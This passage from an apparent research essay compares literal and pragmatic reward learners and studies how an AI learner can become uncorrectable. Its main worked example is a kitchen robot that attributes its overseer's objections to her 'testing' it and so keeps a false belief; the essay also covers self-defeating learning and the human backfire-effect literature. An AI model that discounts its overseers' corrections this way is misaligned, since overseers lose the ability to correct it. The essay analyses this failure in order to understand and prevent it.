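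Milli and Dragan then gave both groups' demonstrations to a literal and a pragmatic learner, which each picked the most likely of the eight reward functions. Their models of both overseers came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). Ho and colleagues had chosen the parameters to make the models resemble these same people. The modeled pedagogic overseer weighs her own points against how much she increases a literal learner's belief in the true reward function.

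The pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal learner did with people who were, as the ranking predicts. The ranking also puts the pragmatic learner first when people are teaching, but the literal learner did slightly better in that case, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pragmatic learner did come first when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its weaker result with people came from differences between the model and real teachers.

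Part of the gap arises because some people who were asked to teach did little teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who played for points, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70.0% of teachers followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy barely changed.

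This can't be the whole explanation, because at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that real teachers also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that the literal learner is more robust to these. The case for the literal learner therefore rests less on the theorem, which covers two known kinds of overseer, than on the pragmatic learner's poor performance with an unknown kind.

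Human learners seem less fragile. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, showed the same demonstrations to new participants and told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to teach. Being told this improved the odds of judging a colour correctly by about 14%, while watching someone who really was teaching improved them by about 50%. If assuming a teacher helps only when there is one, the instruction should have helped less when the demonstrators were playing for points rather than teaching. The study found no significant difference of this kind, though the effect of the instruction was small enough that it could easily have missed one. Still, the result suggests that the brittleness is specific to a particular pragmatic model and that looking for a teacher's intentions need not be harmful in itself.

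### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic learner by giving it a more accurate model of people, in which a person picks each action sometimes as a teacher and sometimes literally. This mixture predicted the teaching group's actions far better than either pure model did, and an even split fitted best. But a learner that used the mixture inferred the reward function no more accurately than before.

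A small example illustrates this. An overseer has one of two goals and takes one of three actions. The data consist of nine cases in which the goal is known. Each of two models gives a probability for each action under each goal.

| Goal | Action | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| First | b | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
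| Second | b | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second | c | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it gives the nine actions four times the probability that Model 2 does. Now let a learner infer the goals from the actions, starting from 50% for each. Actions a and c reveal the goal under both models, so only the three cases of action b matter. Model 1 says that b is equally likely under either goal, so the learner stays at 50% each time, and the probability it gives to the three true goals together is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.125. Under Model 2 the learner gives the second goal 67%. That is right in two cases and wrong in one, and the product is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.148. The model that predicts people worse infers their goals better. (Milli and Dragan print this last product with an extra factor of 2/3, a slip that would reverse the comparison.)

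However, the example depends on a wrong prior. The learner assumes that the two goals are equally common, but the second accounts for six of the nine cases, and the error in Model 2 happens to compensate for this mistake. If the learner starts from the true proportions, Model 1 does better, 0.148 to 0.128.

The general point still holds, because in practice every available model is wrong somewhere. A model can improve its predictions by capturing habits that people show whatever their goals, while still being wrong about how behaviour differs from one goal to another. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already warned that a model might predict someone's choices well and still fail to identify what the person values. A designer who wants to know whether a feedback model is good enough should therefore test it on people whose goals she already knows, and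 count how often it identifies those goals correctly.

### When a literal learner cannot be corrected

So far the literal learner looks like the safer choice. The argument for the pragmatic learner is strongest when the learner starts with a false belief.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) gives the example of a person who wants to make soup with a robot that thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. The literal robot sees the same actions but assumes that she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it learns nothing from her waiting and never finds out that she wants soup.

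In simulations with four recipes and a person whose β was 5, a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a literal person. These are the two matched pairings, so the figures show what teaching can achieve when both sides take part, but not what happens when the robot is wrong about the person.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows exactly when a literal learner gets stuck. A person and a robot take turns to build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other, and each player has one left. The person wants either shape X, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or shape Y, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each misplaced one loses a point.

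The person moves first. If she wants X, her only correct move is to the side. If she wants Y, either move is correct, since the robot can supply the other block. A literal learner that takes her to be perfectly reliable therefore expects a side block every time if she wants X and half the time if she wants Y. Let b be the probability it gives to X beforehand. After she places her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

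P(X | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the same calculation as for the pavement, where b was 50% and the answer was 67%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the result a ceiling because it is the highest probability that any single move of hers can give to X. Making her more reliable cannot raise it, since the formula already assumes she makes no mistakes.

The robot builds whichever shape it finds more probable, so she needs to get X above 50%. Setting 2b / (1 + b) equal to ½ gives b = 1/3. If the robot starts below one third, a side block leaves it still favouring Y, and it puts its own block on top, which completes Y. If she puts her block on top instead, it becomes certain that she wants Y and puts its block at the side, which also completes Y. She has no move that gets her X. (She might try telling the robot what she wants, but it would need a feedback model for orders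 too.)

At b = 0.2, a side block raises the robot's belief in X to 33%. If the overseer is literal, 33% is the correct conclusion from what she did, so this isn't entrenchment. Each further piece of evidence of the same strength would double the odds on X. Three in all would be enough to change the robot's mind, but the shape is finished after one.

A pragmatic learner expects the teacher to think about how a literal learner would react. Suppose b is 0.2 and the teacher imagines a literal learner with a β of 1, who usually picks the better move but sometimes slips. If she wants Y, putting her block on top is worth 1.76 points on average and putting it at the side only 1.32, because a block on top makes the literal learner surer of Y and so less likely to slip. If she wants X, the side is worth 0.68 and the top −0.24. She therefore chooses the top if she wants Y and the side if she wants X,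 so the pragmatic learner can tell which she wants after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this holds however little the pragmatic learner believed in X beforehand, provided that the teacher reliably takes the better move.

That condition is hard to meet. If she imagined a literal learner that never slipped, both moves would be worth the same to her whichever shape she wanted, and the signal would disappear. The fewer slips she expects, the smaller the differences in value between her moves, and the more precisely she has to act on them. When b is below one third, her β must grow exponentially with the β of the learner she imagines.

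It helps that the code is natural, since going to the side is the only correct move for X anyway. Not every code is so natural. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. "Red means red" is a workable convention, but so is "red means blue", as long as both sides expect it. A pragmatic learner that settled on a different convention from its overseer would take every signal to mean the opposite of what the overseer intended.

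### How both results can be right

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to the worry that pragmatic learners are too sensitive to their assumptions about people. They argue that, even if those assumptions are wrong, a pragmatic learner responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome. The block game is consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, although this argument seems to contradict it.

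Their payoffs let us compare all four pairings, which the paper doesn't do. Suppose the overseer wants X 20% of the time and the learner knows this. The literal learner puts its block on top if she went to the side, and at the side if she went on top. The pragmatic learner puts its block at the side in both cases, because it thinks a side block means X and a top block means Y.

| Learner | Overseer | Points if she wants X | Points if she wants Y | Average |
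|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The literal learner always builds Y, which is what most overseers want. The pragmatic learner builds X for every overseer who wants X, but it also builds X for half of the literal overseers who want Y, because they happen to put their block at the side and it takes that as a request for X. The literal learner is therefore safer on average if the overseer may be literal, but the pragmatic learner is easier to correct when the overseer wants something it thought unlikely.

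Which matters more depends on how many overseers teach. At b = 0.2, the two learners do equally well when half of overseers teach. For any b below one third, the break-even share is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b), which rises to 78% when b is 0.1 and to 98% when b is 0.01. When the goal is rarer, a designer must be more confident that people are teaching before she lets one ambiguous move override what the learner already believed. Above one third, the choice makes no difference in this game because both learners place their block at the side.

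These averages depend on the learner's prior being right. Milli and Dragan's proof does too, because a literal learner with a wrong prior no longer makes the best possible response to a literal overseer. Suppose the learner gives X a probability of 20%, but overseers want it half the time. The literal learner then averages 1 point, while the pragmatic learner averages 1.5 even if every overseer is literal. In this game, the pragmatic learner scores higher with literal overseers whenever they want X more than a third of the time and the learner believes they want it less than a third of the time.

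So the literal learner is the better choice when the designer trusts the prior and doubts that people will teach. If she has more reason to doubt the prior, the case for the pragmatic learner is stronger than the ranking suggests. That case is still theoretical, because Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only by computing what ideal players would do in the block game. Milli and Dragan's pragmatic learner also worked well until it was tested with real teachers.

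### Working out whether she is teaching

A learner doesn't have to commit to either assumption. It can infer both what the overseer wants and whether she is teaching, just as it can infer β. Suppose a robot considers the overseer equally likely to be literal or pedagogic, and sees her walk on the pavement. If the grass is fine, a literal overseer would do this 50% of the time and a pedagogic one never would, which averages to 25%. The robot ends up 80% sure that the grass is off limits, between the literal learner's 67% and the pragmatic learner's certainty. If she walks on the grass instead, the robot learns that the grass is fine and becomes 67% sure that she is teaching.

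Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated this with a robot that sorts screws into short and long. In each round, the person points to one short screw. Some people tend to pick the longest screw that still counts as short, which gives the robot the most information about the boundary, and others pick any short screw. A robot that inferred each person's strategy made fewer mistakes than one that assumed everyone used the same strategy. When 90% of people used the informative strategy but the robot started with an estimate of 50%, it eventually did about as well as a robot that was given each person's strategy.

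In that simulation, every person used one of the two strategies on the robot's list. Real people may not, as the failure of Milli and Dragan's mixture model shows. But a study of advice, *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), did succeed with real people. In it, 99 people guided tourists who were picking mushrooms. The guides could give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red one, or describe a feature, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. Some tourists had only one patch to visit and others had several, so some advice had to apply further into the future.

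A learner can misjudge how far ahead the adviser is looking. In an initial simulation in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a pragmatic learner that mistook advice about one patch for general guidance did worse than one that took the words at face value. With 2,772 pieces of advice from real people, the learner that inferred how far ahead each adviser was looking did best, earning an average reward of 0.94 on later choices. Two pragmatic learners that assumed that all advisers looked equally far ahead earned 0.83 and 0.91, and a learner that took the words at face value earned 0.79.

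Every pragmatic learner beat the one that took advice at face value here, the reverse of what Milli and Dragan found. One likely reason is that all the guides knew they were giving advice, so none of them was a literal overseer. People also mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more, so the kind of advice was a clue to its scope, whereas someone walking on the pavement gives no such clue.

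Milli and Dragan suggest working on the overseer instead, by building learners simple enough for people to teach well. Their ranking supports this, because a literal learner can only gain from an overseer who starts to teach, and Ho and colleagues' ordinary algorithm did gain. Some evidence also suggests that people can adapt to a learner's assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people a particular model of preferences, and the model then predicted those people's choices better than it predicted a control group's.

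## When the learner doubts the overseer instead of itself

A learner that infers whether its overseer is teaching can interpret her behaviour better, but the same kind of inference can also protect a false belief from correction. When she objects to something the learner did, the learner may have been wrong, or she may be careless or testing whether it will stand by a right answer. A learner that allows for all of these has to judge how likely each one is, and if it starts out sure of itself, it will mostly attribute the objection to carelessness or testing.

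### Dividing the blame

In an invented example, a kitchen robot puts the glasses on the top shelf (A), but its overseer wants them on the bottom shelf (B). She is a plain overseer, who objects to 90% of wrong actions and 10% of right ones. The robot thinks she might instead be a testing overseer, who objects to 10% of wrong actions and 90% of right ones. At first, it believes there is a 90% chance that she wants A and a 40% chance that she is a testing overseer, and it treats the two as independent. It keeps using the top shelf, and she keeps objecting.

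| What the robot considers | Chance of an objection to A | Belief at the start | After one objection | After two | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants A and is plain | 10% | 54% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 0% |
| She wants A and is testing | 90% | 36% | 74.3% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| She wants B and is plain | 90% | 6% | 12.4% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| She wants B and is testing | 10% | 4% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

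The robot's probability that she is testing rises from 40% to 75% after one objection and 84% after two, then levels off at 86%. Its probability that she wants A falls from 90% to 87% after one objection, then stays near 86% however often she objects. A robot that assumed she was speaking plainly would lower that probability to 50% after one objection and 10% after two.

The belief stalls because "she wants A and is testing" and "she wants B and is plain" predict exactly the same objections. Trying the bottom shelf would not help either, since both predict that she would approve of it 90% of the time. The odds between them therefore stay where the priors put them:

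final odds on A = (P(A) × P(testing)) / (P(B) × P(plain)) = (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6) = 6

With these priors, the robot's belief in A ends slightly lower than it began, so this is a stall rather than strict entrenchment. If the robot had started more than 50% sure that she was testing, her objections would have left it surer of A than before. It would eventually give up A only if it started less than 10% sure that she was testing. If it rules out a plain overseer, a single honest objection raises its belief in A from 90% to 98.8%, because it takes the objection as a sign that it was right.

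Suspecting that the overseer is careless does much less damage. Suppose the robot again assigns a 40% probability to the alternative to a plain overseer, which is now one who objects half the time whatever the robot does. Its belief in A then falls to 76%, 62% and 48% after one, two and three objections, and it switches shelves. A long run of objections is unlikely from someone who objects at random, but expected from a tester.

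The overseer can repair the damage by approving of something they both know is right, such as washing a dirty glass before putting it away. A plain overseer approves of a right action 90% of the time and a testing one only 10%, so each approval divides the odds that she is testing by nine. After the long run of objections, one approval cuts the robot's belief in A from about 86% to 40%, and a second cuts it to 7%, even though neither approval has anything to do with shelves. The robot had attributed the objections to testing, and once testing becomes unlikely, they count against A.

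She could also approve of the washing before any dispute arises. One such approval lowers the suspicion from 40% to 7%, and two objections are then enough to bring A down to 44%. But no approval can help a robot that gave a plain overseer a probability of zero, since Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the evidence. Approvals would also be weak evidence if the robot suspected a subtler tester who answers honestly in easy cases.

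The repair also depends on how the robot stores its beliefs. Keeping a probability for every combination of goal and overseer takes a lot of memory when there are many of each, so a designer might keep just two probabilities, one for A and one for testing. After the first objection these are 87% and 75%, the same as before. But at the second objection, the robot treats them as independent. It suspects her largely because it was so sure of A, but the two probabilities don't record that connection, so it counts the suspicion as new evidence for A. Its belief in A rises to 94%, and to 99% after a third objection. If she then approves of the washing, the robot will trust her more, but its belief in A will stay at 99%. The same priors and objections as in the original example now produce entrenchment in the strict sense.

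### Goals and irrationality look alike

The robot's inability to tell the two explanations apart is a small case of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

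For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the behaviour whatever reward function it is given. So an observer cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, even if it can predict every action perfectly. A machine in this position risks high regret, because whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

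Unlike most results of this kind, this one holds even if the learner prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, and some absurd explanations contain hardly anything else. For example, the person might want nothing and be following a fixed routine, she might want exactly what she does at every moment and so be perfectly rational, or she might want the opposite of everything she does and fail every time.

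The reversed explanation is a more serious problem. It is the true account of what she wants and how she goes wrong, except that the reward function is negated and the planner flips the sign back before it starts. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer. A testing overseer who wants A is the plain overseer who wants B with the signs of both the reward and the planner flipped, so neither more objections nor a preference for simpler explanations would have helped the robot.

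Armstrong and Mindermann are less certain that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They conjecture that it is, because human biases take a lot of detail to describe. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to say by how much. The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could devise a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, and there is no agreed standard for calling such a language unreasonable.

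People do work out each other's goals and failings every day, and often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. The kitchen repair used one, because the robot and the overseer both assumed that washing a dirty glass is right. Without some such assumption, her approval would have been as ambiguous as her objections.

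Asking the overseer how rational she is would only give the learner one more piece of behaviour to interpret. People's judgements of their own values also shift with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Another suggestion is to treat biases as the best use of limited thinking time, which would tie the planner to the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is extremely hard to do in practice, and it wrongly assumes that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

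They are more hopeful about a learner that starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts its model of the planner to fit what the person does. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, a learner often benefited from knowing just the type of a person's bias, which also suggests that rough assumptions can be very useful. Both approaches rely on assumptions put in by hand, which the theorem shows are necessary. For a designer, the result is mostly a reason to examine carefully which overseers the learner considers and how likely it thinks each one is. If the kitchen robot had given testing a probability of 5% instead of 40%, the objections would have brought A down to 32% without any repair.

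### How people take corrections

People face the same problem whenever someone tells them they are wrong, and psychologists have studied their responses for decades. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) starts with astronomers. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and so discovered Neptune. He explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, and until his death he believed in a planet, Vulcan, that doesn't exist.

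Gershman calls the belief at stake the central hypothesis, h, and the assumption that links it to the evidence the auxiliary hypothesis, a. If the evidence shows only that h and a cannot both be true, then

P(h | evidence) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

Suppose h is "I am good at this" and a is "this feedback is fair", and someone who thinks a is 60% likely gets a bad review. If she was 90% sure of her ability before the review, she is still 78% sure afterward, but if she was 50% sure, she drops to 29%. A strong prior and a plausible excuse are enough to produce this kind of resistance, even without wounded pride. But under this formula, bad news always lowers the belief at least a little. Doubting the feedback can weaken a correction, but for the correction to strengthen the belief, the learner needs a stronger doubt, such as a suspicion that the feedback is the reverse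 of the truth.

People seem to take account of where feedback comes from. In an experiment by Gershman and colleagues, players chose between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. Some players knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Players learned more from rocks when the tycoon might interfere than when the bandit might, which is correct, since only the bandit could have planted them. They also favoured good news overall more than the set-up justified.

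A classic experiment is harder to explain as sensible inference. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) gave 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and told each she had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had fixed the results at random in advance. Participants' views of their own ability still reflected the feedback, even though it was now worthless and should no longer have affected them. So did the views of people who had watched both the test and the debriefing. When the experimenters also explained how impressions can outlast their evidence, the false self-perceptions generally disappeared.

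These participants understood and accepted the debriefing, so they were not explaining it away by doubting whoever gave it. They behaved more like the robot that stores two separate figures, which can learn that the source of a belief was unsound without revising the belief.

In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper had 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, read about two fictional studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it didn't. Although both sides had read the same evidence, each reported being more convinced of its original view. Lord and colleagues did not object to people judging unwelcome evidence more harshly, but they thought it was a mistake to then treat that judgment as further support for the belief that had justified the harshness.

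Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, reply that this can be good reasoning. If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, and two people differ only in how likely they think that hypothesis is, their beliefs must move in the same direction. Their beliefs can move apart if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about. For example, two spectators may agree that white is winning an unfinished chess game but draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger, because each thinks a different player has white.

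To apply this to the death penalty, Jern and colleagues imagine Alice, who is 80% sure that it deters crime and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. She also assumes that studies usually get the answer right if the experts are right, but are equally likely to come out either way if the experts are wrong, because researchers' bias then works against the facts. Two studies that contradict each other therefore suggest to her that the experts are wrong, and since she thinks they probably disagree with her, this supports her own view. With the paper's figures, her belief rises to about 88%. A single study against her view would have lowered it to 67%, so even in this model one contrary study does not backfire.

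Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 students' answers are consistent with this kind of reasoning. They tested the idea by asking 417 people to diagnose made-up diseases using two medical tests that disagreed. In one condition, the background information gave people good reason to dismiss the test that contradicted their diagnosis. When the experimenters pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43% of people in this condition grew more confident in their diagnosis, compared with 22% in the control condition. Without that prompt, the most common response was to grow less confident, the opposite of the predicted change. Jern and colleagues call these results qualified support for their idea, which seems fair.

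No account of this type can justify a learner that expects to become more confident whatever it hears. *Rational Polarization* points out that standard Bayesian reasoning requires a person's present opinion to match her own estimate of what her opinion will rationally be later. Even the kitchen robot that ruled out a plain overseer obeys this rule. An objection raises its belief in A from 90% to 98.8%, but an approval would have lowered it to 50%.

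People do break the rule. In the experiments in *Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2025), people saw data that could have come from more than one process. The most common response was to put full weight on the process that best fitted the data, and biases in how people weighted the processes often made them more certain whatever the data were. A robot that did this in the kitchen would decide after an objection that she is testing, and after an approval that she is plain. Its belief in A would rise to 98.8% in both cases.

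### The backfire effect

If doubting the source often made corrections backfire, ordinary fact-checks should strengthen the errors they address. Nyhan and Reifler reported this in a 2010 paper and called it the backfire effect. In their first experiment, in 2005, students read a mock news article with or without a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed Iraq had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives, and when Nyhan and Reifler repeated it the next spring with a simpler article and question, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. A correction about tax cuts did backfire in that second experiment.

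Larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, described an early version of a study by Wood and Porter in which 8,100 people saw corrections on 36 topics. Only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired. The final version, *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017), covered more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, and found that none of the corrections triggered backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant shift towards the facts on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. The two experiments in *Processing political misinformation* also found no backfire related to people's politics.

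The death penalty result has fared no better. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reports three large survey experiments that found no backlash. One included a repeat of the 1979 procedure, and people again said their views had moved further apart. But the original study had no control group. When the researchers compared people randomly given different evidence, both supporters and opponents had moved towards the evidence they saw.

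*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes considerable evidence that people still rely on misinformation in their reasoning after a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. So people's usual mistake is to update too little, as Gershman's formula would predict, and they rarely update in the wrong direction. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* similarly views the most damning violations of Bayesian updating as exceptions.

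The result was even more encouraging in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards then argued for it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. In the debriefing, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. When the ordinary GPT-4o had argued for the theory, the debriefing cut belief by 15.4 points, again to below the starting level.

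The debriefings differed, which may be why this looks like the opposite of what Ross and colleagues found. The 1975 students learned only that their feedback meant nothing. Costello and colleagues discredited the source and also supplied arguments against the theory, which would explain why belief ended up lower than at the start. The beliefs in their study were also new, and concerned theories that people had picked because they were unsure of them.

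### What carries over to machines

The same calculation of blame applies to any learner that infers its overseer's reliability along with her wishes, but human motives for stubbornness may not. In research that Gershman reviews, people who expected to rank low in intelligence or looks would pay to avoid finding out. A robot running Bayes' rule has no such feelings to protect, but the kitchen robot was stubborn without them.

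The failure to find a backfire effect is less reassuring than it seems. The experiments show that people seldom treat a correction as evidence for its opposite, presumably because few of them suspect that a news article is a test. People share broadly similar assumptions about what others intend. A machine gets its assumptions from a designer or from training data, and nothing guarantees that it will consider a test by its overseer as unlikely as most people would. If it considers a test likely, we can infer little from experiments on newspaper readers about how it will respond to a correction.

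Perseverance may be a bigger problem for some machines than for people. A learner that keeps a joint belief about goals and overseers, or a record of the feedback behind each conclusion, can undo the effect of feedback that turns out to be worthless. A neural network trained on that feedback usually keeps only the changed weights, and telling it afterwards that the feedback was random doesn't change them back. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether their beliefs persist in this way.

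## When acting on a wrong belief produces evidence for it

The kitchen robot kept its false belief because two explanations predicted the same objections. It never changed its behaviour, so the objections didn't change either. But most learners act on what they conclude, and their actions affect the feedback they get next. A learner that draws a false conclusion from accurate feedback may then behave in ways that make the conclusion look true.

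### The least wrong hypothesis

With enough data, a learner that uses Bayes' rule normally finds the truth, provided that the truth is among its hypotheses. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens when it isn't. The learner's belief settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, the measure of error that Hong and colleagues used, or on several hypotheses if they tie. As a formula, the divergence of a hypothesis θ is

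D(θ) = Σ Q(y) × log(Q(y) / Qθ(y)), summing over every possible observation y

Here Q(y) is the true probability of y, and Qθ(y) is the probability the hypothesis gives it.

Suppose an overseer approves of 90% of a learner's answers, but the learner considers only two possible rates, 75% and 99%. The 99% hypothesis is closer in percentage points, but its divergence from the true rate is 0.144, compared with 0.072 for the 75% hypothesis. This is because objections occur ten times as often as the 99% hypothesis predicts. After 90 approvals and 10 objections, the odds in favour of 75% have risen about 1,300-fold. The learner becomes practically certain of a false approval rate, and further accurate verdicts tend to make it more certain.

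Berk's learner only watches. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended the idea to learners whose actions influence what they see. The best-fitting hypothesis then depends on what the learner does, so each action's divergence counts in proportion to how often the learner takes it:

K(θ) = Σ π(a) × D(θ, a), summing over every action a

Here π(a) is how often the learner takes action a, and D(θ, a) is the divergence between the true results of that action and the results θ predicts. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner believes only hypotheses that minimise K given its behaviour, and it chooses the best action given that belief. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles at such an equilibrium. Some learners with wrong models never settle and keep switching between actions.

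One of their examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so her response has no effect. He will usually do better after a bad performance and worse after a good one, but she doesn't allow for this. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, she sees an average gain of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and an equal fall after praise. She concludes that criticism improves his performance and praise worsens it.

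The instructor also loses points for giving an undeserved verdict. Suppose she loses 2 points for each standard deviation between the performance and the average, and gains 1 point for each standard deviation of improvement in the student's next performance. She then starts to criticise performances slightly above average, because she thinks the improvement will outweigh the penalty. She now praises only the better performances, which are followed by larger falls. Eventually she praises only performances more than 0.88 standard deviations above average, and the average fall after praise grows to 1.4 standard deviations.

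### Self-defeating learning

No hypothesis the instructor considers fits her data exactly, so a careful instructor might notice that something is wrong. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied cases in which the wrong explanation ends up matching the average result perfectly. In their model, a person's output depends on his action, his ability and some fact about the world that he doesn't know. He is certain that his ability is higher than it is, but otherwise he reasons correctly. When the results disappoint him, he blames the unknown fact, adjusts his action to fit his new belief about it, and gets worse results.

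A profit equation from a later laboratory experiment makes it possible to follow this step by step:

output = (ability + effort) × quality − effort² / 2

A manager runs a project of unknown quality. Effort earns more when quality is higher, and the last term is its cost, so the best effort is always equal to the quality. His true ability is 20, but he is certain that it is 80. The true quality is 50, and he starts out believing exactly that. He therefore chooses an effort of 50 and expects an output of 5250, but an accurate report tells him that it was 2250. Since he won't question his ability, he looks for a quality that would explain the report:

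believed quality = 50 × (20 + effort) / (80 + effort)

At an effort of 50, he infers a quality of 26.9. He cuts his effort to match, output falls, and he needs an even lower quality to explain the new output. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table ignores random noise and assumes he explains only the latest report.

| Report | Effort | Output he expects | Output reported | Quality he then believes in |
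|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 5250 | 2250 | 26.9 |
| Second | 26.9 | 2516 | 1984 | 21.9 |
| Third | 21.9 | 1996 | 1856 | 20.6 |
| Fourth | 20.6 | 1857 | 1817 | 20.2 |
| In the limit | 20 | 1800 | 1800 | 20 |

In the limit he gets exactly the output he expects, so he has no reason to revise his belief. Yet the most he could have produced with his real ability was 2250, his output at the start. If he had been unable to change his effort, his belief would have stopped at 26.9 and his output would have stayed at 2250. Acting on what he learned made his belief less accurate and reduced his output by a fifth.

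Heidhues and colleagues call this self-defeating learning. They prove it happens if the best action rises with the unknown fact but not with ability, and the person starts at or close to the best action. The manager meets both conditions, since his best effort depends only on quality. Under further technical conditions, beliefs are certain to converge to the resting point.

Raising the penalty for a wrong action makes the final belief less accurate. Suppose that output is ability plus the unknown fact, minus a penalty for any gap between the fact and the action, and that the true values of ability and the fact are both 0. Someone who overrates his ability by 10 ends up believing that the fact is −20 if the penalty is 0.5 points per unit of gap, and −50 if it is 0.8. With a higher penalty, his mistakes reduce his output more, so he has a larger shortfall to explain.

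### Why underconfidence usually does less harm

With the penalty at 0.8, the person who overrates his ability by 10 loses 40 points. Someone who underrates his by 10 ends up believing that the fact is 5.6, and loses only 4.4 points. At first his results are better than he expected, and he credits the world rather than his ability. He changes his action to suit this more optimistic view, but the change lowers his output, and the disappointing result moves his estimate back towards the truth. For output of this form, Heidhues and colleagues prove that an underconfident person always loses less than the amount by which he underrates himself. An overconfident person can lose any multiple of his error.

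This bound doesn't hold for every kind of output. Suppose the manager's true ability is 80 and he is certain that it is 20. His estimate of quality jumps from 50 to 92.9, falls to 76.6, and eventually settles at 80. Acting on his belief brings him closer to the truth than he would have been with his effort fixed at 50, but he still loses 450, as much as the overconfident manager. That loss is a smaller share of what he could have made, which is 5250, compared with 2250 for the overconfident manager.

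### Low marks as a fact about the marker

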